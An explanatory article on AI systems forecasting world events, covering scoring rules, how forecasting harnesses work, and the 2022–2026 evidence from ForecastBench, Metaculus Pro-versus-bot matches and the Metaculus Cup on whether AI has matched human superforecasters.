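# AI forecasting of world events: the gap with human superforecasters and its causes

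## Forecasting questions, scoring rules and how an AI forecaster works

AI forecasting of world events is the use of artificial intelligence to estimate how likely future events are. A system might forecast whether a president will still hold office on a given date, or what gasoline will cost next month. These systems use large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage, and which can also read news reports and answer with a probability. Researchers compare the systems with people, and the strongest human opponents are forecasters with long records of accurate predictions. As late as mid-2025, these forecasters clearly beat the AI systems. In a tournament that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran from January to April 2026, a team of ten such forecasters still finished ahead of a team of ten AI systems, but by a margin small enough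 to be chance. Researchers now disagree about what caused the gap and whether it has closed.

Researchers call this kind of forecasting judgmental. A statistical forecast extrapolates from many past observations of the same quantity. There are few such observations for wars and coups, so a judgmental forecaster relies on news, history and reasoning about the specific case. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) note in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that an analyst forecasting the spillover effects of the Syrian civil war, for example, cannot observe thousands of versions of it.

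### What a forecasting question contains

A warning that something "might happen" is almost impossible to check. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the phrase can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, and that a forecaster who appears to be wrong can always claim that the event nearly happened or will still happen. Forecasting platforms rule out these excuses by fixing the event, the deadline and the rule for deciding the answer before anyone makes a forecast.

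*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a typical question from April 2023, which asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 1. Forecasters could read in a short background text that SpaceX had its launch license and had called off an attempt on April 17 because of a frozen valve. The resolution criteria, the rules for settling the answer, required the rocket to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on April 30. The answer would therefore be Yes even if the rocket exploded a minute into the flight, but No if it exploded on the pad. Starship lifted off on April 20, so the question resolved Yes.

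That is a binary question, with two possible answers. Metaculus also asks numeric questions, such as the average US price of a gallon of regular gasoline in April 2026 (it turned out to be $4.103). For these, the forecaster spreads probability over the range of possible values. In a multiple-choice question, the forecaster divides 100% among listed options, such as four bands for March 2026's rank among the warmest Marches on record. Binary questions made up 56% of the Spring 2026 tournament, and two-thirds of them resolved No, close to the platform's usual share.

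All of these questions are about what will happen. Conditional forecasts (what would happen given some other event) and causal forecasts (what would happen if someone brought that event about) are harder to score.

### Superforecasters and other human benchmarks

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) traces the practice of checking forecasts against outcomes to the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock began collecting predictions that events could prove right or wrong. By 2005 he had about 29,000 of them from 284 experts. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models.

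To find out how well people could forecast at their best, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at forecasting hundreds of geopolitical events between 2011 and 2015. One 2011 question, listed in *Compromising improves forecasting*, a reanalysis of the data, was whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through January 31, 2012. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped to run, won in all four years. It recruited volunteers online, trained them in probabilistic reasoning, let many of them work in teams, and each year moved the most accurate 2%, called superforecasters, into elite teams.

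Tetlock and colleagues found that superforecasters did not slide back toward the average in the year after they reached the top 2%, as most should have if they had got there by luck. Some experts whom the project consulted had expected the label to mean little. The superforecasters' averaged forecasts in the second year beat the accuracy goals that IARPA had set for the fourth. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* attributes their accuracy to cognitive ability, practiced skill, motivation and a stimulating team environment. Top performers on the open platform run by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, can now qualify to join its superforecasters, according to the company's *Who are the Superforecasters?*

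Studies also use two other human benchmarks. One is Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, a separate group from the superforecasters. Metaculus selects them for an excellent record on its site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Many studies instead use the crowd forecast, usually the median of everyone who answered a question. The crowd is a strong benchmark, since its combined forecast on Metaculus has ranked among the top ten participants in every two-year period since 2016.

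### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so any forecaster with useful knowledge should beat that score.

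Squaring the error means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called "proper". A rule that simply awarded the probability a forecaster gave to the correct answer would not be proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die. The true chance is about 17%, but under this rule a forecaster scores higher on average by claiming 5%. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives a short proof that the Brier score, where lower is better, is proper. If an event has true probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while forecasts of 90% and 50%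 both have an expected score of 0.25.

Metaculus uses logarithmic scores instead. Its head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities two forecasters gave to the actual outcome. Zero means equal accuracy. If the bots give 60%, the Pros give 75% and the answer is Yes, the bots score 100·ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. If the answer is No, the relevant probabilities are 40% and 25%, and the bots score about +47. If the Pros' probability is correct, three in four such questions will resolve Yes, and the bots will average about −5. A steady difference of 15 percentage points in the middle of the range therefore changes the score by only a few points per question on average.

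The two rules diverge near 0% and 100%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% on an event that happens gains less than one head-to-head point. If the event does not happen, the same move loses 230 points, but raises the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998. A single overconfident miss can therefore change the result of a logarithmic comparison over a hundred questions. Metaculus limits this effect by accepting binary forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%. On numeric questions, it applies the same logarithm to the probability density that a forecaster assigned to the true value. To rank many participants, it uses a peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's.

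### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasters can earn the same Brier score in different ways, because the score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

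Suppose 30 out of 100 questions resolve Yes. Anna answers 30% to all of them. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. Ben answers 90% to 40 of the questions, of which 24 resolve Yes, and 10% to the other 60, of which 6 resolve Yes. He is badly overconfident in his 90% forecasts, since only 60% of those events happen, but he has separated the likely events from the unlikely ones.

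Nechepurenko and Shuvalov set out a standard formula from 1973, in which the Brier score equals uncertainty plus calibration error minus discrimination. Statisticians call the last two terms reliability and resolution. Uncertainty is the base rate times its complement, here 0.3 × 0.7. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each pile, weighted by pile size. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each pile's observed frequency and the overall base rate, weighted the same way.

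| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, always 30% | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Ben, 90% or 10% | 0.210 | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.186 |
| Ben, with 90% corrected to 60% | 0.210 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 |

Correcting Ben's forecasts requires no new knowledge about the world. Anyone with his record on past questions could work out that events he gives a 90% chance happen 60% of the time, and adjust his future forecasts by formula. Anna needs better information or better reasoning, which a formula can't provide. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, so Brier scores from two different sets of questions are a poor basis for comparing two forecasters.

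### From question to probability

A language model learns from text that its developer collected up to a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. That text contains little or nothing about later events, so a model that forecasts from its training alone can be months out of date. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a program fetches current documents, mostly news, and gives them to the model before it forecasts.

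The cutoff lets researchers test a model without waiting for events to happen. In a backtest, the model forecasts events that have already happened but that its training data do not cover. For this kind of test, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, sorted more than 200 gigabytes of news articles by date, so that a model could read only what people could have read at the time. The choice of simulated forecasting dates can also give the model a hint of the answer. A question of the form "Will X happen by June?" can close early only if X happens, so dates spaced up to the day the question actually resolved could reveal that it closed early. Halawi and colleagues therefore spaced their dates between a question's opening and its scheduled close.

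Their system shows the basic sequence. A language model first breaks the question into sub-questions and turns them into search queries; for an election, these might cover campaign finances and economic indicators as well as the polls. News services return articles, and a cheaper model rates each one for relevance from its title and first 250 words. The system discards the low-rated articles, summarizes the rest, and passes the 15 most relevant summaries to the forecasting model. That model restates the question, writes arguments for and against, weighs them to reach a first estimate, and then checks the estimate against historical base rates and for over- or underconfidence. The system collects six forecasts this way and combines them using a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of outliers.

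Metaculus runs a simpler version and publishes the prompt, the text that the model receives. In Spring 2026 it entered 65 of its own bots, which shared this prompt and differed mainly in their language model. One question that season was whether OpenAI would file the first paperwork for a stock market listing before March 15, 2026. The bot runs a search, then builds the prompt from the question, its background, the resolution criteria, a news summary and today's date. The prompt tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job and that the news summary comes from a research assistant.

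Before giving a probability on its last line, the model has to write down how much time remains, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and two scenarios, one ending in No and one in Yes. For the OpenAI question, the status quo outcome is No, because a Yes would require some new step by the company before the deadline. The prompt also includes the reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", which is sensible advice on a platform where most binary questions resolve No.

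The bot repeats the forecast five times and submits an aggregate, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. If five runs produced 4%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 30%, the one high run would pull the mean up to 10.6%, while the median would be 6%.

The forecasting harness is everything around the model, from the search to the averaging. Recent harnesses leave more of the research to the model. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several agents each choose their next search based on what they have already found. A supervising agent then identifies their disagreements and runs further searches to resolve them. The last step is a statistical correction of the kind that would help Ben. The Good Judgment Project had done something similar with its human crowds. When many forecasters each hold a different piece of the evidence, their average is too close to 50%, so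 the project might raise a combined 70% to 90%. Mellers and colleagues report that teams of superforecasters didn't need this adjustment because they had already shared what they knew.

### Results from 2022 to 2024

AI did poorly in the first large tests. On true-or-false questions from forecasting tournaments, the best model that Zou and colleagues trained picked the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 92% for the human crowd and 50% for guessing. Their models were small even by the standards of the following year.

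Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in a live three-month tournament on Metaculus. GPT-4 had no news search and worked only from the background text that came with each question. On 23 binary questions it had a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.07 for the median of the human crowd. Its score was not statistically distinguishable from that of a forecaster who answers 50% to everything. This does not prove that GPT-4 had no forecasting skill, because a test with so few questions could easily have missed a modest advantage over 50%. Its deficit against the crowd, however, was far too large to be noise.

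Halawi and colleagues built a system that combined news search with fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the models' own reasoning that had beaten the crowd). On 914 questions that opened after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the crowd scored 0.149 and the full system 0.179. Without fine-tuning, the system's score worsened to 0.186, and without news search as well, it worsened to 0.206. News search therefore improved the score by about 0.020, nearly three times as much as fine-tuning did, but the full system still trailed the crowd by 0.030.

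Much of that remaining gap came from questions where the crowd was nearly certain. On these, the system hedged and seldom gave very low probabilities, which Halawi and colleagues suspect was a result of the models' safety training. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system did about as well as the crowd, scoring 0.238 to the crowd's 0.240. Averaging the two forecasts, with four times as much weight on the crowd's, gave a score of 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone.

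*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reported a more optimistic result the same month. It compared the median forecast of 12 language models with the human crowd's forecast on 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament with 925 human participants. The models scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, a difference well within chance. But 31 questions are too few to show that the two are equally accurate. The paper's equivalence test could only rule out a difference larger than 0.081, and Halawi and colleagues had measured a shortfall of 0.030 on a much larger set. Pooling the models also may not explain the result, since GPT-4 alone scored 0.15.

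The human score changed more than the AI score. In the tournament a few months earlier, GPT-4 had also scored 0.20, while the crowd had scored 0.07. The most likely reason for the near tie is that the second set of questions was harder, at least at the early stage when the researchers recorded both sides' forecasts. On hard questions, even good forecasters' scores move toward 0.25. The models were also clearly biased toward Yes, with an average forecast of 57% although only 14 of the 31 questions resolved Yes. Most of the models were poorly calibrated.

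When Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 the crowd's median forecast and let it revise its own, its score improved from 0.17 to 0.14. Simply averaging its original forecast with the crowd's median made better use of the same information, giving a score of 0.13.

All of these studies compared AI with open crowds. Later in 2024, the benchmark ForecastBench began comparing AI with superforecasters, and Metaculus began a series of bot tournaments that compared AI with Pro Forecasters.

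## The view that AI systems have drawn level with top human forecasters

In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that this had probably been true at the time but that AI was now close to human performance. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and so has a stake in the answer.

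The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), writing in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance at traditional forecasting questions". Alexander uses "traditional" to mean plain questions about whether something will happen, and leaves open how well AI handles conditional and causal questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is Philip Tetlock, was more cautious in July 2026, when it announced that AI models had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters on its benchmark.

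The evidence for this view comes from FRI's benchmark, Metaculus's series of matches between its Pro Forecasters and bots, and the results of the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament.

### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks FRI puts 500 binary questions to AI systems on its benchmark, ForecastBench. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from data series such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period that winter than its average over the previous year. Another was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-meter individual medley a month later.

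The other half are market questions, which FRI takes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In the same round, these included whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September, and whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. FRI scores the two halves separately and averages the results, so each half counts equally. All the questions are about future events, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data.

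In July 2024 a group of superforecasters answered questions from the benchmark, and their median forecast has been the main human standard since. The median forecast of members of the public is a second standard.

FRI keeps two leaderboards for AI. On the Baseline leaderboard, models work without tools or extra training, so changes in scores reflect changes in the models themselves. The Tournament leaderboard allows anything, including search, fine-tuning and combinations of several models, and shows how accurate AI forecasting is at its best. Systems on the Tournament leaderboard also receive the market's forecast for each market question, typically dated ten days before their answers are due. A system appears on either leaderboard only 50 days after its first forecasts, when enough questions have resolved to give a reliable score.

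The superforecasters and the newest AI systems answered entirely different questions, two years apart, so their raw Brier scores can't show which group forecasts better. FRI therefore uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which penalizes a forecaster less for doing badly on a hard question and gives less credit for doing well on an easy one.

FRI measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's own Brier score. If the market gave 90% to something that then happened, its score was 0.01 and the question counts as easy. If it gave 20%, its score was 0.64 and the question counts as hard.

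Dataset questions have no market, so FRI estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model, a regression that treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question. It can compare forecasters who have no questions in common, as long as other forecasters' answers link the two sets of questions. Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 on a set of questions in 2024. An older AI model scored 0.15 on that set and 0.20 on a set from 2026, and a new system scored 0.15 on the 2026 set. The older model did 0.05 worse on the 2026 set, which suggests that those questions were harder by that amount. Subtracting 0.05 from the new system's score gives 0.10, the same as the superforecasters' score.

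The actual calculation uses a chain of many models, but it makes the same assumption, that those models were equally good at forecasting in both periods. The chain was already necessary for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, because that model and the superforecasters had no questions in common. Bastani and colleagues had to estimate the gap between them entirely through the other models in the chain.

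### ForecastBench results, October 2025 to October 2026

In October 2025 the superforecasters led the Tournament leaderboard with an adjusted score of 0.081. GPT-4.5 was the best model, with 0.101. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0% and perfect foresight earns 100%, the superforecasters reached 68% and GPT-4.5 reached 60%. The public's median forecast, which had ranked second to the superforecasters a year earlier, had fallen to 22nd.

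GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.131, and Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that continued, AI would catch up with the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They thought AI could already do better than these scores suggested, because the models they ran had simple prompts and no access to news.

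GPT-4.5's score somewhat overstates its forecasting ability, because on market questions it mostly repeated the market forecast in its prompt. But copying can't explain the progress on the Baseline leaderboard, where models don't see the market's forecast. Scores on market questions there were improving by 0.036 a year, more than twice as fast as on the Tournament leaderboard.

FRI then opened the Tournament leaderboard to outside teams. According to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, two entries had tied for second place by January 2026, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. One was a preview version of xAI's Grok 4.20. The xAI team gave the model web search, search on the social network X and a programming tool, and averaged eight of its forecasts for each question. The other entry came from the startup Cassi AI, whose harness splits a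 question into sub-questions, retrieves recent documents, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

The drop from 0.020 to 0.017 is a poor measure of how much AI improved in those three months. Grok's score of 0.102 was nominally no better than GPT-4.5's in October, yet in January Grok ranked above every model FRI ran itself. The superforecasters' score had also changed, to about 0.085, although they had made no new forecasts. Presumably the estimates of difficulty had changed as more questions resolved. Adjusted scores are therefore best compared within one edition of the leaderboard. Bastani and colleagues again projected parity for November 2026.

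In March 2026 FRI began reporting results on a new scale, the Brier Index, where perfect foresight earns 100 and answering 50% to every question earns 50. The ranking of forecasters stays the same. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters then led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8.

The wider debate started in early July, when Alexander published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander extended the trend for plain language models to July 2026, then added nine months of progress to account for the effect of a harness. This put the best AI systems at about 31 points on a graph where the top Pro Forecasters had 36, and implied that AI would draw level in about six months. But the estimate of the harness effect was about nine months old, and several people in the field told Alexander it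 was too small. A few top superforecasters said they were no longer confident of beating the bots.

FRI responded later that month with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A statistical test showed no significant difference between the superforecasters and the best system, an improved version of Cassi's. The one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, but this is weaker evidence of parity than Cassi's result because a modest real deficit could easily produce p-values of that size. FRI announced this four months before the date it had projected, but well within the projection's interval.

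Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before. FRI considers these questions the better test of humanlike forecasting. They concern one-off events that call for judgment more often than dataset questions do. Dataset questions reward looking up figures and working out base rates, which suits a language model. AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 AI entries ranked above them by July on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions.

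In *Not So Fast*, the superforecasters' company Good Judgment disputes the conclusion, partly because systems can see market prices. FRI itself warns that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It also interprets its results as parity, not superiority, because many systems' confidence intervals overlap with the superforecasters'.

However, the superforecasters' median is a demanding standard. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post pointed out that a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member, so a system that equals the superforecasters' median may be better than most individual superforecasters. The comparison with a human crowd is fairer for a combination of several models, such as Cassi's, than for a single model.

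By the fall, the best specialized AI systems had almost closed the gap with superforecasters at the top of the leaderboard. Harford gives the superforecasters 68.9 on the Brier Index and the AI systems 68.8. Language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61, close to the 62.8 scored by ordinary people.

FRI planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in fall 2026, which would let people and current AI systems answer the same questions again. It had published no results from that round by early December.

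### The Metaculus matches between Pros and bots

Metaculus has people and bots forecast the same questions in the same week, so their scores can be compared without adjusting for question difficulty. In 2024 it began paying ten Pro Forecasters to answer 100 questions from its bot tournament, and it has kept the format with small changes.

In the Spring 2026 season, which Metaculus describes in most detail, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Metaculus chose about a third of the questions, largely at random, for the Pros to answer as well, which left 99 for the comparison. The Pros had three days for each question and worked in a private tournament where they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of the three days, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

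Metaculus then compared a team of all ten Pros with a team of the ten bots that ranked highest on the 198 questions the Pros did not answer. Ranking the bots on the shared questions, which were used to compare the teams, would have favored bots that got lucky on those questions. For binary questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score in every match so far. A negative score means the Pros were more accurate. The last column converts the score into the probability the bots typically gave the actual outcome, as a share of the probability the Pros gave it. For numeric questions, the comparison uses probability density.

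| Season | Head-to-head score | 95% interval | Bots' probability as a share of Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 (derived from the p-value) | 100% |

For the first four seasons, the bots showed no sign of catching up. Their worst result came in the second quarter of 2025, when Metaculus calculated a p-value of 0.00001 for the Pros' lead. The intervals in that period were wide, and Metaculus notes that the bots' true level might have been about −15 throughout. When the bots next faced Pros, in January 2026, the deficit had shrunk from 20 points to about one.

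The Pros still won the Spring match. They gave the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, which almost evened out the average. The bots did better than the Pros on numeric questions (3.47) but worse on binary (−2.51) and multiple-choice ones (−5.02). There were only nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus advises against drawing conclusions from any of these subsets. However, the binary questions most resemble those on ForecastBench, and the bots were about twice as far behind on them as they were overall.

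The Summer match was closer still. The Pros led by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1.

### Individual Pros and individual bots

Individual rankings favor the humans more than the team scores do. When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots together on the 99 shared questions in Spring 2026, Pros took the top nine places. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth, and one Pro finished below two bots. In Summer 2026, the closest season so far, Wilson reports that Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

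Part of the human lead in the Spring ranking came from bots missing questions. Metaculus ranks by total score, so a bot loses points whenever a technical failure makes it miss a question on which it would have done well. GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.49 points over 94 questions, and the Pro directly above it averaged 20.57 over 98. Another bot, Preseen-Chestnut, came 15th by total score but had the fifth-highest average in the top 20. However, it answered only 71 questions and may have been lucky in which ones.

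Each Pro could also read nine other Pros' forecasts and comments before settling on a number, so the Pros were not really working as individuals. The bots had no access to the Pros' thinking.

This may help explain how the bots tied as a team but lost individually. If the Pros had already absorbed one another's insights, taking the median of their forecasts would add little. Bots that worked separately would make more independent errors, and a median removes many of those. The Spring results fit this explanation, since the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while small teams of bots scored about −2. The best AI forecast available to a decision-maker in 2026 was therefore a combination of several systems, which is also how Cassi builds its ForecastBench entry.

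### What 99 questions can detect

A difference too small to be statistically significant may still be real. The interval for Spring 2026 runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result is compatible with a Pro lead of almost five points or a bot lead of more than two. A five-point lead would matter, since it is roughly the average gain from forecasting 75% when that is the true probability and a rival forecasts 60%.

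The width of the interval shows how many questions it would take to settle the matter. The interval extends 3.62 points to either side of the average. This margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions would cut it in half. For an average difference of 1.25 points to be significant, the margin has to fall below 1.25. If scores continue to vary as much from question to question as they did in Spring, that requires

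99 × (3.62 / 1.25)² ≈ 830 questions.

At about 100 shared questions per season, Metaculus would need more than eight seasons to collect 830. If the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points, even 830 questions would give a statistically significant result only about half the time, because the average difference in any sample will be above or below the true one. An 80% chance of detecting the lead would require about 1,650 questions.

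By the same arithmetic, with 99 questions and the Spring season's spread, a true lead of 3.6 points would be statistically significant about half the time, and a lead of about five points would be about 80% of the time. A lead of 10 or 20 points, such as the Pros had in 2024 and 2025, would almost certainly show up. The Spring result is therefore strong evidence that the old gap has gone, though it gives little indication of whether a small one remains.

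The Summer difference is small but imprecise. A p-value of 0.935 for a difference of 0.26 implies a margin of error of about 6.3 points either way, compared with 3.62 in Spring. The bots improved by one point between the two seasons, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784). Pooling both seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an estimate of about −1.0, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. This is the best available summary of how the bot team compares with the Pro team in 2026, although the bot team's members can change from season to season.

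### AI systems in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament that both people and bots enter. It has many more entrants than the Pro matches, and AI systems have climbed steadily in its rankings.

| Cup | AI system | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Result of June 2025 | Metaculus's own bot, running OpenAI's o1 | 25th |
| Summer 2025 | Mantic | 8th |
| Fall 2025 | Mantic | 4th |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen | 3rd |
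| Summer 2026 (standings on August 20) | laertes | 1st |

Mantic, a British startup, was the first to place a bot in the top ten. Ben Wilson, the engineer who runs Metaculus's comparisons of people and AI, urged caution about that result in a magazine report that the Guild of Scientific Troubadours reposted as *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). The contest had only 60 questions, and most of the contestants were amateurs. De Neufville reports that Preseen placed third in Spring 2026. On August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Cup, and de Neufville lists Cassi fourth and Mantic fifth. In September, The Economist reported on AI's success against leading human forecasters, and Alexander cites its article as evidence that AI now equals or beats them. The Fall 2026 Cup has no final placings yet because it runs until January 1, 2027,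 according to Metaculus.

A high rank among hundreds of contestants is less impressive than it sounds, because many of them answer only a few questions. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus reports results for its own bots, which use the simple shared prompt. One of them came 37th of 551 in the Summer 2025 Cup, in the top 7%. It was also 37th among the 51 contestants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was one of these regular participants, and it finished in the bottom third of that group. In Spring 2026, another Metaculus bot came 33rd of 1,130 overall and 33rd of the 54 regular participants.

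Mantic's and Preseen's results remain impressive after the same correction. Mantic's eighth place in Summer 2025 was roughly eighth among 51 regulars. A Metaculus bot's results imply that there were about 42 regular participants in the Fall 2025 Cup, where Mantic came fourth, and about 54 in Spring 2026, where Preseen came third. Both systems finished near the top of a field of committed forecasters, some of them highly skilled, while Metaculus's simpler bots finished in the lower half.

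Mantic came eighth, then fourth, and stood fifth in August 2026. Any one of these placings could be luck, especially with so few questions, but all three are less likely to be. Tetlock and colleagues also judged superforecasters by whether their performance persisted, though with a much larger sample than three seasons of one company's results. De Neufville, whose associates at Preseen did well in the Cup, calls such tournaments closer to exhibition matches than to stringent head-to-head competitions.

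### Why the change is plausible

In 2025, de Neufville doubted AI for two reasons. Language models did not seem able to reach new insights near the limits of human knowledge, and they lacked the unspoken sense of how things tend to go that people get from experience. The first reason no longer held once models began to solve important open problems in mathematics. De Neufville still thinks people generally have better judgment, but now believes it matters less in forecasting than it had seemed to.

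On this account, human forecasters often rely on judgment and experience because they don't have time to collect every historical precedent or read every relevant document. An AI system can do much of that work. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic documents published by Ethiopia's electoral board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

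De Neufville also lists faults that AI forecasters still have. They can't open some web pages that people can read, and they sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much or miss connections that another forecaster would see. Giving them access to more web pages looks fairly easy, so de Neufville thinks these systems are still some way from the best performance they can reach. The other faults are harder to fix, but human forecasters share them.

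If this explanation is right, general models should soon reach parity too, because the models inside the specialized systems do most of the reading and reasoning. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialized forecasters, and predicted that they would match top humans by the end of the year.

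## The view that parity with superforecasters has not been shown

The most persistent critic of the parity claim is Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, nonprofits and businesses. It stands to lose customers if software can do the same job. In its July 2026 reply to FRI, Good Judgment argues mainly that FRI's comparison cannot establish parity. It adds that language models have not equaled superforecasters in its work for clients, but it gives no figures and admits that the sample is small. Good Judgment does not dismiss AI in the reply, and uses it to draft questions and reports.

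Superforecasters had raised some of the same objections months earlier. When FRI surveyed several groups about AI progress, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human standard on ForecastBench by 2028, sooner than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many who expected an early AI win also thought it would prove little, because the benchmark's design favors AI.

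### A human standard from July 2024

ForecastBench compares AI systems with forecasts that 39 superforecasters made once, on July 21, 2024. Good Judgment objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed, and that superforecasters "left the track two years ago". The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the problem.

The superforecasters answered questions about 2024 with the information available in 2024, so their forecasts are still valid. The weak point is the adjustment used to compare their scores with scores on today's questions. On market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's best system has an adjusted score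 of −0.0220. The two adjusted scores are comparable only if the market was as hard to beat on the 2024 questions as on the recent ones.

Dominus tested one way this assumption could fail. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%, so a set with many uncertain questions would improve the score of whoever answered it. Correcting for the mix of prices in the 2024 set moved the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. That rules out one source of bias, but the markets could have become easier or harder to beat for other reasons.

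A more serious problem is the small human sample. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and these determine half of their overall score. The 95% interval for their adjusted market score runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, so their true advantage over the market could be twice what FRI measured, or almost nothing. Cassi's lead over them, 0.0047, is small compared with that uncertainty. The interval for Cassi's score is about as wide, from −0.0403 to −0.0055. Testing AI on more questions could narrow Cassi's interval, but not the superforecasters'.

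Superforecasters also objected that AI gets many attempts. FRI tests new entries every two weeks, and one survey respondent wrote that "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". The top system among several hundred probably owes part of its rank to luck. This is a good reason to doubt that Cassi's system is better than the superforecasters, but a weaker one to doubt parity, since systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also came close.

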